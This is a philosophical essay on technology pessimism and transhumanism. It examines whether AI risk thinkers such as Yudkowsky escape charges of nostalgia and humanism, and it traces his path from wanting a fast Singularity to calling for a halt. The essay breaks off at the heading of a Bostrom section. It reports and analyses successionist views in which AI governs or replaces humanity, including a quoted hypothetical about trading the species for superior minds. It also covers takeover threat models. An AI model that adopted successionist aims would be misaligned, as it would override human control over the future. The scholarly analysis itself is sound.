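# Transhumanism, AI successors and the charge of technology pessimism

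## Heidegger, Ellul and Mumford, and the charges of nostalgia and humanism

Classical technology pessimism is the twentieth-century view that modern technology as a whole, not just particular dangerous machines, threatens human freedom or meaning. Its best-known exponents are the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), the French historian and lay theologian Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) and the American historian of cities and machines Lewis Mumford (1895–1990). By the end of the century their standing had dropped, partly because they were accused of nostalgia and humanism. The nostalgia charge is that a critic of technology is mourning a lost and idealised past. The humanism charge is that a critic assumes a fixed human essence, or sets humans apart from and above their artefacts.

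Some of the people who warn today that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity also want far longer lives and far better minds than humans now have, and a few would accept machines as humanity's successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom are the usual examples of people who both warn about AI and want radical technology. Such warnings can sound like a continuation of the tradition of Heidegger, Ellul and Mumford, which has been accused of nostalgia and humanism. Whether wanting radical technology clears today's critics of the same charges depends on what exactly the charges are and how well they fitted the three earlier writers.

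### Three accounts of modern technology

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger argues that technology is a way in which things show up for people, and that modern technology makes everything show up as a resource. He accepts that technology is also a set of tools, good or bad depending on use, but thinks this description misses what matters. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, whereas people mine coal and stockpile it so that it is ready to make steam for a factory. Once a hydroelectric plant stands in the Rhine, the river counts as a supplier of water pressure, or as a stop on a tour for holidaymakers. Heidegger calls things held ready in this way "standing-reserve", and he calls the way of seeing that makes them so "Enframing". He thinks people are treated as resources too, and points to the phrase "human resources" and to a forester who walks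 the same path as his grandfather but now serves the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. He considers lethal machines a lesser danger than people losing every other way of encountering the world and failing to notice the loss.

Ellul defined "technique" as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in whatever people do (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*). This includes financial modelling and traffic planning as well as machines. The main claim of *The Technological Society* (1954 in French, 1964 in English) is that technique drives itself. The more efficient method wins because it is more efficient, each advance makes further advances easier, and moral judgement from outside cannot affect the process. Ellul's clearest example is automation in industry and the military. Observers see an economic or political decision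 there, but Ellul thought that the technical possibility came first and the reasons followed. The New Atlantis adds the newer example of standardised tests. Once they exist, everyone from legislators to pupils works at raising the scores, and the purpose of schooling is forgotten.

Mumford started from the organisation of people rather than from equipment. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he argued that the first great machine was made up of the labourers, overseers and scribes who built the Egyptian pyramids under a divine king. This "megamachine", as he called it, could move huge amounts of stone with very simple tools, but it turned each worker into an interchangeable component. Mumford thought that the twentieth century had rebuilt it with nuclear weapons, computers and a military and scientific bureaucracy. He was therefore criticising a form of power, and much technology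 fell outside his criticism.

Heidegger and Ellul, at least, were making a different kind of claim from someone who warns that a particular AI system may kill everyone. According to Feenberg's *Heidegger and Marcuse*, Heidegger saw the danger less in any threat to human survival than in the absorption of people into Enframing as raw material. That objection would still apply to an AI that every safety engineer considered safe. So when defenders of AI risk thinkers say that these thinkers are nothing like Heidegger, they are right partly because the thinkers are worried about a different danger, regardless of how enthusiastic anyone is about technology.

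### The nostalgia charge

The charge of nostalgia can mean two things, which are easily confused. It can mean that the critic attacks technology because he misses an older world. It can also mean that, whatever his motive, he judges modern technology against an older way of life without giving a good reason for using that life as the standard.

Critics were already explaining technology pessimism by the pessimists' backgrounds in 1962. At a conference on technology in Santa Barbara that year, as The New Atlantis recounts, the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt attributed Ellul's gloom to "a diet of printed paper", whereas optimists like himself had grown up among wood shavings and iron filings. In *Looking Backward, Looking Forward* (2000), the American philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg describes how a similar diagnosis had become common by the end of the century, when many readers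 took the critique of modernity for "nostalgic longing for a past that is forever lost" and that had not been so great anyway. Feenberg mostly reports this opinion rather than sharing it, since he thinks the pessimists understood something true about technology as power over people.

In France, the philosophers Luc Ferry and Alain Renaut made the accusation political. According to Flipo's *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique* (2014), they treat modernity as one package that includes democracy, human rights and technology. They argue that artifice frees people from inherited orders, so anyone who attacks it must want a fixed order back. Ferry and others later used Heidegger's Nazi Party membership to link critics of technology to Nazism. Flipo replies that the Nazi regime glorified technology. This is a fair answer to guilt by association, but it doesn't settle anything about Heidegger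 himself.

A bad motive can lower the trust a critic deserves when readers have no good way to check the critic's claim, although it does not make the claim false. Much of this literature is difficult to check in that way. One sociologist complained that nobody could falsify Ellul's thesis because it was largely true by definition. The accusation about motive therefore has some force here that it would lack against, say, an epidemiologist with a data set.

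The accusation about the standard goes deeper, and Feenberg makes it himself in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*. He is suspicious of Heidegger's "tendentious contrast" between a Greek craftsman piously making a chalice and a modern dam that seizes the Rhine. Heidegger draws the same contrast throughout his essay, setting the windmill against the power station, the peasant's field against the "mechanized food industry", and the old wooden bridge against the dam. In each pair, the older thing leaves nature alone or looks after it, while the newer thing dominates it. He gives no examples of cruel old practices or gentle new ones.

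Feenberg's *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology* describes a case that helps show why the choice of standard matters. Missionaries in Australia gave steel axes to anyone who helped with the mission's work. In the Aboriginal community concerned, only adult men had owned the stone axes, which they lent to women and children under customary rules. Once the steel axes were in general circulation, the community's trading relations, social hierarchy and even cosmology collapsed. Feenberg tells the story to show that replacing a tool can mean replacing a culture. But the same change also brought a real gain, because women no longer had to borrow axes, and a critic who judges it by the old order will count only the loss.

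Heidegger anticipated the charge of nostalgia. He insists that thinking through what the Greeks thought "is not the absurd wish to revive what is past". He also writes that there is "no demonry of technology", and he rejects both cursing technology as the devil's work and pushing on blindly with it. Feenberg concedes that Heidegger "rejects technical regression" and proposes no return to the Greek worldview. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, goes further, using him as a guide to gene editing and generative AI and anticipating a "dangerous but still promising future".

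Tabachnick, however, argues in *Heidegger's Essentialist Responses to the Challenge of Technology* that Heidegger, in embracing the Nazis, was calling for the violent recapture of a pre-technological world, and that he later gave up on National Socialism as the means but never rejected the goals. The charge that nostalgia motivated him therefore has biographical support for the 1930s. His later essay does not recommend going back, but this does not answer the charge that he judges the present by the standard of the past, since he could do that without wishing to return to it.

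Ellul's critics mostly called him a pessimist and a fatalist, which is close to the charge of nostalgia but not the same. A later essay on his work in The New Atlantis quotes his denial that he was a pessimist, "neither by nature, nor doctrinally", alongside an interview in which he admitted being "by nature rather pessimistic". These statements contradict each other, so the denial is weak evidence. His method is a better defence. *The Technological Society* describes where things will probably go if people fail to assert themselves, and Ellul kept his account of freedom and hope for separate theological books. He complained that nobody was reading the two together. Neither part of his work gives much support to the charge of nostalgia. The closest he came to a remedy was an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. This would require restraint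 from now on, but no return to the past.

The label fits Mumford worst. In the reading notes on Feenberg that make up much of P2P Foundation's *Technology, Modernity, and Democracy*, Michel Bauwens lists Mumford with Heidegger and the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse among critics who are "often anti-modern". Mumford did admire medieval towns, but in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) he also placed great hopes in electricity as a cleaner successor to coal and steam. In the 1960s he contrasted "democratic" technics, which were small in scale and directed by their users, with "authoritarian" ones. He judged technologies by their scale and by who controlled them, so he wasn't against technology itself, and his test doesn't depend on belief in a past golden age.

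### The humanism charge

Here too there are two complaints. One is that the critic assumes human beings have a fixed nature, which technology violates. The other is that the critic divides humans from their tools and ranks the humans higher. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon objected to this division in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), calling the opposition between culture and technology false and arguing that a facile humanism hides how much human effort and thought a machine contains. Dominique Bourg, another French philosopher, argues in a passage quoted by Flipo that humanity has never existed without technical objects, because language and the handling of objects developed together. Nobody can therefore separate "humanity in itself" from "technique in itself" and set the two at odds.

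Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, and Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science and feminism, gave the complaint its widest audience. According to Feenberg, they hold that people belong wholly to the technological society around them, and that there is no suppressed alternative in which "man", or "Dasein" (Heidegger's word for the human way of being), would be fully itself apart from its tools. Haraway's image for this is the cyborg, part organism and part machine. Latour answered the Rhine example in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991) by arguing that whatever is sacred in an old landscape is also present at the hydroelectric plant.

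Ferry and Renaut defend humanism and accuse the critics of hating humanity, yet their argument is much the same as the charge of humanism: humans have no essence beyond their power to remake themselves, and critics of artifice deny this. Because both sides use the word "humanism", asking what a critic assumes about human beings is safer than asking whether the critic is a humanist.

Heidegger assumed less about human beings than his accusers suppose. In November 1946 the French philosopher Jean Beaufret wrote to ask him what role remained for humanism in his thinking. The Heidegger scholar Andrew J. Mitchell notes that the reply, the *Letter on "Humanism"*, was Heidegger's first publication after the war, at a time when the French denazification committee had banned him from teaching. In it he goes through the traditional definitions of the human being (the rational animal, the person, the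 compound of spirit, soul and body). He does not call them false, but he objects that humanism "does not set the humanitas of the human being high enough". He thinks people are distinguished by their openness to being, to the fact that anything shows up as anything at all, which is a way of existing that no list of traits captures.

This gets him clear of the usual fixed natures. It does nothing about the ranking. If anything, humans end up on a higher and lonelier step, as the only beings through whom a world appears, and Heidegger still complains that technology has touched man "in his essence". Two points count in his favour. He is scathing about man's posing as "lord of the earth", so the special standing is no licence to dominate. And Flipo observes that *Being and Time* (1927) makes the use of tools one of the basic structures of human existence, which is hard to square with the idea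 that Heidegger sets people against technique as such. (Flipo also leans on the English title of the technology essay to argue that its target is modern "technology" alone. That is weaker, because the German title has *Technik*, a word that covers both.)

Ellul and Mumford are more open to the charge of humanism than Heidegger is. Ellul thought that obeying many motives, and not reason alone, was "an important keynote of man", and he feared technique because it removes that variety. Mumford based *The Myth of the Machine* on the thesis that language, ritual and dreams did more than tools to make people human. A reader who believes that people have no fixed nature will reject both premises. It is less clear that holding such a premise is a fault, since a critic with no view of what is good for human beings could not say what technology harms.

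### Transhumanists, posthumanists and successionists

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, including ageing and death. Transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean a being that is descended from humans or made by them, and that has capacities far beyond any present human's.

Academic posthumanism has little in common with transhumanism beyond the word "posthuman". It is a position in the humanities, and the blog Thought Leader uses the term in this sense when it calls Haraway and Latour "posthumanist" scholars. They claim that people are already so mixed up with their tools that there is no pure human core to defend. Accepting this doesn't commit anyone to wanting to live to 500, and a transhumanist who does want that can still believe in a thoroughly traditional rational self. An academic posthumanist might well turn the charge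 of humanism on a transhumanist, arguing that the promised superior being is still the traditional human master of nature, equipped with better technology.

Successionism is the view that AI may or should take humanity's place. It comes in two kinds:

- Control successionism is the view that AI, not humans, should decide the future. Its mild relatives are quite ordinary, such as the hope that incorruptible AI systems might run some institutions better than officials do. The full version takes the choice of ends away from people as well.
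- Experiential successionism is the view that a world with AI minds and no humans could be as good as or better than a human one. This needs an assumption that the control kind can do without, which is that AI systems can have experiences that matter.

A person can hold either kind of view without the other. Someone might want AI to govern while humans live on comfortably under its care. Someone else might think a world of happy AI minds would be as good as ours and still insist that people decide whether it comes about. A transhumanist need not hold either view, and those who want to abolish ageing generally hope to go on living themselves.

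### The argument from enthusiasm

The argument from enthusiasm is the claim that AI risk thinkers escape the nostalgia and humanism charges because they want radical technology. It has a bad version, in which loving technology makes someone's warnings about it true. The strong version claims less:

1. The nostalgia charge succeeds against a warning only if dislike of technology or longing for an earlier world explains the warning, or if the warning takes an earlier world as its standard.
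2. The humanism charge succeeds only if the warning relies on a fixed human essence, or on ranking humans above the things they make.
3. Some people who warn of AI catastrophe wanted radical technology, advanced AI included, before they began to warn, and they want it still.
4. When someone wants a technology and warns against building it now, dislike of that technology cannot explain the warning, and longing for a world without it is a poor explanation too.
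5. These people measure the catastrophe against a future that technology would make possible, and not against the past.
6. Someone who would welcome posthumans or AI successors neither treats human nature as fixed nor ranks humans above everything they could make.
7. So neither charge succeeds against these people's warnings.

Premise 4 is the main support for the claim about motive. People reason the same way in everyday life when they give more credence to an admission that goes against the speaker's interests. A transhumanist who asks for a halt to AI development may be giving up a personal chance at a vastly longer life, so the charge that he just doesn't like machines is no longer a serious one.

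Enthusiasm can also distort judgement, though. Someone who hopes that AI will end death must believe that AI could become extremely powerful, and the fear of AI catastrophe depends on the same belief. So that hope might lead people to overestimate what AI can do, and therefore how dangerous it is, even if they don't dislike technology. Premises 1 to 6 don't address this possibility.

Feenberg's most serious complaint about the classical pessimists is probably that their determinism turns technology into a destiny that nobody can steer. People who like technology can be determinists too. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine and a technology enthusiast, describes technology as something like an organism that follows its own urges, and The New Atlantis rightly groups him with Ellul on this point. Tabachnick thinks the complaint is unfair to Heidegger, since people can still respond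 well or badly to technology even if they do not control how it reveals the world. An AI risk thinker who calls the arrival of superhuman AI inevitable would be open to the same objection as the pessimists.

The records of Yudkowsky and Bostrom bear most directly on premises 3, 4 and 5, which concern what they wanted, whether they still want it, and what they think a catastrophe would destroy. Premise 6 looks weaker when applied to outright successionists, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, Google's co-founder Larry Page or the writer Daniel Faggella, who may have given up on a human essence only to replace it with intelligence. Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, who both work on AI risk, attach conditions to acceptable successors, which raises the opposite worry that they have reintroduced a human standard. Even if premise 5 is true, it may not help its holders much if the AI critics Timnit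 Gebru and Émile Torres are right about what the hoped-for future contains, or if readers of Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders are right that the older pessimists saw dangers that a future-facing standard leaves out. The whole argument also assumes that the humanism charge is worth escaping, which the philosopher Bernard Williams and Pope Leo XIV give different reasons to doubt.

Nobody knows how many people fit premise 3. No published survey seems to have asked people who worry about AI catastrophe whether they hold transhumanist views, or compared their general attitudes to technology with everyone else's. Several of the field's founders came out of transhumanist circles, but many researchers and policy specialists with no such background have since joined, so the founders are a poor sample. Until there is such a survey, the argument can only be applied to one person at a time, and Bostrom's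 hopes are not evidence of what another person who signs an open letter on AI risk believes.

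## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from hurrying the Singularity to calling for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and rationality. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He has spent most of the years since warning that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, would probably kill everyone. Before that, he wanted people to build it as quickly as possible. Much of the evidence for his earlier view survives in the archive of the Extropian mailing list, which transhumanists used in the 1990s, so readers can check whether his enthusiasm came before his warnings.

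### Getting there as fast as possible

In a post headed *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, told the Extropian mailing list about two new web pages. *Algernon's Law* was a guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology. *Staring Into The Singularity* tried to convey how incomprehensible any being smarter than a human would be, and it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Singularity, an idea he took from the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the point at which minds smarter than humans start making still smarter minds, so that people can no longer predict what happens. Even some Extropians found this excessive. Two weeks later, in a thread on "Singularity-worship", one of them objected that there was no heaven and would be no Singularity, and that a posthuman future would take hard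 work. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, pointed to his practical guide as proof that he was not idle.

The meaning of life was only "interim" because he did not know the real one. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), later reconstructed the argument he had relied on in 1997:

1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none is.
2. If none is, every choice is worth the same, and this possibility drops out of any decision.
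3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
4. Humans have argued about the meaning for millennia without settling it, so they need a smarter mind to find it.
5. Building superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

If *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, and *D* is how much better it would be to build superintelligence in that case, then the expected advantage of building it is *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is always zero, so the decision is the same for any *p* above zero. Yudkowsky also answered the objection that superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right, in which case building superintelligence could not be wrong.

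Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he did not trust his memory of all this, but the central step also appears in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). There he accepts that all goals may have zero value and says that this possibility "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

The young Yudkowsky also concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it. He reasoned that intelligence plainly has something to do with ethics, since nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a puzzle about when to cooperate) to a chimpanzee. *Singularity Analysis* gives a more technical reason. He held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that a mind which keeps rewriting itself will keep the goals it has good reasons for. A goal that a programmer merely put there has no such reasons behind it, so if it is lost in one rewrite, it won't come back. He gave an 85 per cent chance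 that beyond some level of intelligence the well-founded goals are certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design. He thought it was wishful thinking for people to expect their upgraded selves to go on enjoying chocolate.

None of this guaranteed that humans would survive. He wrote that their fate depended on whether superintelligences still needed atoms, whether they valued humans and, if so, whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". If they valued humans, people might become superintelligences themselves, or live in a simulated world until they grew up. He said he hadn't "the vaguest idea" which would happen.

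Yudkowsky was willing to go ahead with the Singularity despite the risk to humanity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a post to the Extropians, he was still sure that superintelligences, which he called "Powers", would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". Five days later, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he told the list that he expected the Singularity to come through AI and that "we will not actually be the Singularity". In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that the role of humanity is "to become or create our successors".

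This is successionism, mostly of the control kind, since the superior mind would work out what matters and then act on it, whether or not that left room for people. In 1998 Yudkowsky already thought superintelligence might kill everyone. He later stopped believing that if it did, it would have a good reason.

### How the argument came apart

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls reading *A Step Farther Out* at age nine, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. From then on he divided the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. He counted theologians among the opponents, describing them as "calling for a return to a perfect age that never existed", which is more or less the nostalgia charge. His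 first doubts were about nanotechnology.

In 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow technophiles say that it would be easy to defend against molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He replied that diamond walls do not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had been stronger than defence since 1945. As he remembers it, this debate was when he first noticed that technology could wipe out all intelligent life originating on Earth. He decided that people had to run "full steam ahead on AI" to get superintelligence before nanoweapons. He had already been planning to do that, so the discovery changed only his reason.

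The important change in Yudkowsky's thinking began in 2000 with a question that seemed minor, whether some people might still prefer an AI not to kill them even if life has no meaning. On his own premises he could ignore the question, because in a meaningless universe there is nothing wrong with ignoring people's preferences. But he says in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) that he thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new institute and would probably prefer not to die whether or not life had meaning. He did not want Atkins to have reason to regret helping, so he started to ask how a programmer would write a fallback morality into an AI in case it did not discover one itself.

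The zero in the formula was wrong. People want things whether or not the universe gives them a reason to, so they care what happens in the case he had set to zero. His assumption that *D* was positive was also doubtful. He had expected a superintelligence to find out what was right and then do it, but he now thinks he had confused "right" with "able to compel any mind whatever". If no argument compels every possible mind, a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and be unmoved by it.

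Yudkowsky took some years to admit this. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated an AI's helpfulness or hostility as dependent on design decisions. But he recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that at the time he still thought of the design work as a contingency plan for an unlikely event, and had not conceded that the 1997 argument was mistaken. By May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he was calling the definition of a friendly AI's goals a life-or-death problem. That December, he referred in a mailing-list post to his earlier mistake about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

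The argument he ended up with reverses the one about fading goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, Yudkowsky argues on his website, Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want to kill people and can see that the pill would lead him to. In the same way, a mind that can rewrite itself precisely will judge each possible change by the goals it already has, and will tend to keep them. In 1998 he had expected self-improvement to wash out whatever goals the programmers put in. Now he expected it to lock them in, including the careless ones. (The argument depends on the mind having fairly coherent goals and being good at predicting its own behaviour, which he grants by calling it rough. But the danger does not depend on the goals staying put. They could drift, and as long as nothing steers the drift towards kindness, people would be no safer.)

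In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether superintelligent beings would renounce violence because they would see that it is stupid. Yudkowsky thought this naive. He replied that an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips makes no reasoning mistake, because it is not trying to answer the question "What should I do?" in the human sense. He argued that all the humans who ever lived occupy a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. Almost any mind in that space would have some use for matter and energy, and human bodies contain both. This answers the questions he could not answer in 1998. Superintelligences would probably want the atoms, and they would not value humans unless someone had worked out how to make them do so.

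Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence does not bring good values with it is now one of the less disputed parts of his case. When he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny a list of premises, Caplan agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". Some moral realists still reject the claim because they expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover moral truths and act on them. Yudkowsky could be wrong to have abandoned that position, but he knows it well because he held much the same view in 1998.

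On the same website he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Quoting the 1998 posts as his present opinion would therefore be unfair, but they are still good evidence of where he started.

### Humanism without exceptions

In the short essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that transhumanism is ordinary humane morality without the exceptions. If a six-year-old girl is lying on a railway track, people should save her. If a man of 45 has a debilitating illness, they should cure him. The obvious general principle is that life and health are good and that death and sickness are bad. This principle has no age limit, so it also covers a person of 95 dying of old age, or one of 120 starting to feel slightly ill. Anyone who disagrees has to say at what age life stops being good, and why. Yudkowsky calls transhumanism simpler because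 the rule "requires fewer bits to specify" without an exception for age.

He treats intelligence in the same way. Suppose lead poisoning threatens to lower a boy's IQ from 120 to 110. Preventing this would be good. Suppose also that his sister has an IQ of 110 and that a safe technology could raise it to 120. If 120 is better than 110 for the boy, it is better for her too. Yudkowsky sets no upper limit on this reasoning and extends it to lifespans of a million years.

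This is a strong argument about ageing. A critic could explain the case of the girl just as well with a different rule, such as that people should get to go on with lives they want to continue, but that rule has no age limit either. It only adds a person's own wishes, which the essay leaves out and which Yudkowsky seems to accept. In a conversation quoted by the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Yudkowsky sees "the case for letting an existing person choose" eternal youth without any upgrade to the brain.

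The argument about intelligence works for a gain of ten IQ points but gets weaker as the gains grow. Saving the girl is good for her because she is still there afterwards. After repeated upgrades, it is less clear that the original person is still there. Yudkowsky had listed this problem in *Singularity Analysis*, in a scenario where humans are upgraded until "nothing remains of the old personality". (He rated the scenario improbable and added that the old self might survive as a kind of backup.) If that happened, the final being might be splendid, but nobody would have saved or improved the original person. A critic can therefore accept each small step and still want a limit somewhere, and that limit need not be an arbitrary exception.

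The claim of continuity has some historical support. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces transhumanism to the rational humanism of Bacon, Locke and Kant. But Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* defines transhumanism partly in terms of overcoming "fundamental human limitations", and plenty of humanists think that some of those limitations, above all mortality, help give a human life its shape. They would say that Yudkowsky has removed something from humanism along with the exceptions. He does show that a humanist who already thinks death is simply bad has no good reason to stop favoring longer life at 95.

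As for the humanism charge, Yudkowsky does not think human nature sets a proper lifespan or level of intelligence, but he does believe in a fixed list of goods. He writes that life, health, beauty, happiness, fun, laughter, challenge and learning are good, and that "this does not change for arbitrarily large amounts of life and beauty". Nine years earlier, he had told people who hoped superintelligences would share their favourite values that "your pet motivation isn't going to make it".

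The change of mind that alarmed Yudkowsky about AI also made him more of a humanist. While he believed that any sufficiently clever mind would find the true values, he had no reason to protect human ones. He had a reason once he believed that what humans care about exists only in one small corner of the space of possible minds, and would disappear unless someone deliberately carried it over. An academic posthumanist could fairly ask why values that come from one species' history should govern the rest of the future. Part of Yudkowsky's answer, in his remarks about paperclips, is that there is no neutral mind to appeal to, and that a being with other goals has not refuted human ones. That defends caring about human values, but gives him no argument that would persuade anyone who doesn't share them.

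### A halt now, superintelligence later

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now runs MIRI, argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. Sigal Samuel's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 per cent and that Soares puts them above 95 per cent. Their reasons concern how companies currently make AI. Engineers understand the parts of a television and how they fit together, but they "grow" a language model by training it on huge amounts of text, and nobody understands exactly how the resulting numbers produce its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that alignment (making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers or humanity intend) is nowhere near ready, and that governments should stop all attempts to build superintelligence, bombing data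 centres if necessary.

They don't think the problem is insoluble. Yudkowsky told Samuel that alignment is possible in principle, and that superintelligence is desirable because humanity will need it to settle other solar systems before the sun dies. MIRI has taken the same position. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, but added in a footnote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". In an update at the end of that year, MIRI explained that it had adopted the new strategy because alignment research was slow. It had begun to scale back its work on alignment in late 2020 and 2021. MIRI (2025) repeated the aim of a worldwide shutdown the following April.

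This makes Yudkowsky and Soares very different from the classical pessimists. Unlike Heidegger's objection to modern technology, theirs would no longer apply if somebody solved alignment. They also do not measure the loss against any earlier age, since MIRI fears that people will "squander" potential.

They also avoid the determinism that Feenberg found in the older writers, although Yudkowsky came to this position late. In 1998 he wrote that some generation would sooner or later have to choose between Singularity and extinction, and asked why anyone should put that choice off. Even in the interview with Horgan, when he was already worried about AI, he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay it for very long. The book, by contrast, says that humanity "could still decide not to build it".

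Torres, who wants a permanent ban, accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author of hiding from their readers that they eventually want superintelligence. They have hardly kept this secret, since it appears in the footnote to a communications strategy and Yudkowsky told Samuel about it for publication. But most buyers of a bestseller won't look in that footnote, and the omission matters to anyone deciding whether to support them. People who never want superintelligence and people who want it later can campaign together for a halt, but they will split when someone announces that alignment is solved, which the book's title doesn't indicate.

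### Being replaced by something better

Yudkowsky has gone further in conversations quoted by Torres, a hostile critic who nonetheless includes the conditions he attached. In late 2024, Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He later spoke with Daniel Faggella, who hopes that humanity will create a worthy successor. There he considered a hypothetical in which people could get godlike superintelligences that still cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun, but only by sacrificing the whole human species, and the sacrifice was sure to work. In that case, he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off," but he insisted that people don't actually face this choice.

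Torres takes the remarks as proof that Yudkowsky does not care whether the human species survives, but the hypothetical doesn't prove that. Someone who would kill one person to save a million if there were no other way may still care a great deal about that person, and will look hard for another way. The answer does show that Yudkowsky would put a future full of caring, conscious, happy minds above the survival of humanity if he could not have both.

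That answers the humanism charge as far as rank is concerned, since he does not place humans above everything they could make. But it fits poorly with the 2007 essay. A rescuer who pulls the girl off the track is doing something for her, and would not think it just as good to let the train hit her and then create a happier child. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people (usually those alive now), Faggella's trade is a massacre with no benefit to offset it. Yudkowsky can accept the trade only if "life is good" means that the universe should contain good lives, whoever has them. The essay does not distinguish this reading from the person-affecting one, which gives it most of its appeal.

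Yudkowsky's current position obviously resembles his thinking in 1998, when as a young man he asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die for something greater. But back then he left the superintelligence to decide what counted as greater, and whatever it did with people would be right by definition. Now he sets out beforehand, in terms that any human can recognise, a test that a superintelligence can fail.

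The same standard exposes Yudkowsky to a complaint that nobody could bring against Heidegger or Ellul, that he judges people defective by comparing them with what they might be. In another conversation that Torres quotes, he wonders whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman children are an option, and he compares choosing an ordinary child to deliberately having a disabled one. He raises this as a question, but it follows quite naturally from the case of the boy and his sister.

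### Where the alarm came from

Yudkowsky's history shows that neither nostalgia nor dislike of technology motivates his warning. The evidence doesn't depend on his later account of himself, because he wrote the posts of 1996 to 1999 before he had any warnings about AI to defend. As a child he felt contempt for people who feared machines. He made a life plan that depended on superintelligence, and he developed an elaborate argument for ignoring the danger. He later gave up that argument and stopped wanting to hurry superintelligence, but he remained hopeful about it.

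His enthusiasm may have distorted his judgement in another way. He changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want, but much less about how powerful it would become, or how abruptly. *Singularity Analysis* already describes a "Transcend Point", beyond which each gain in an AI's intelligence lets it improve its own efficiency enough to produce an equal or larger gain. He gave Horgan much the same account years later. Suppose an improvement of size *d* makes an AI clever enough to find a further improvement of size *k* × *d*, and so on. The total is *d*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …). If *k* stays below 1, the total levels off at *d*/(1 − *k*). If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the AI far surpasses its makers. A less explosive AI with bad goals could still do terrible harm, but the near-certainty that everyone dies is harder to defend without something like this runaway growth.

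Yudkowsky believed in that case when he longed for the Singularity, and he expected it early. Torres lists a 1996 forecast that it would come in 2021, which Yudkowsky soon changed to 2025, and a later one that his own institute would build superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". Both forecasts were too early. That does not refute the mechanism, but it is what one would expect from someone who hoped for more than the evidence supported.

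When Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", and that this never works. He was right, and the same objection applies when the psychology favors him. His change of mind is a reason to take the warning seriously, since he had a strong incentive to find a flaw in it. But the value of *k* and the difficulty of giving a mind the goals its makers intend are facts about algorithms, and don't depend on what Yudkowsky used to hope for.

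## Nick Bostrom: existential risk as the loss of a posthuman future

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford and gave the study of AI risk much of its vocabulary. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+. Bostrom shares Yudkowsky's hopes for much longer lives and much better minds, and he agrees that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. He has published two calculations that start from these hopes but lead to opposite advice about how fast to develop advanced technology. In 2003 he concluded that people who care about all future lives should accept almost any delay for a little more safety. In 2026 he concluded that people who care only about those now alive should often accept a large risk of extinction to avoid a long delay.

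### Staying human as a catastrophe

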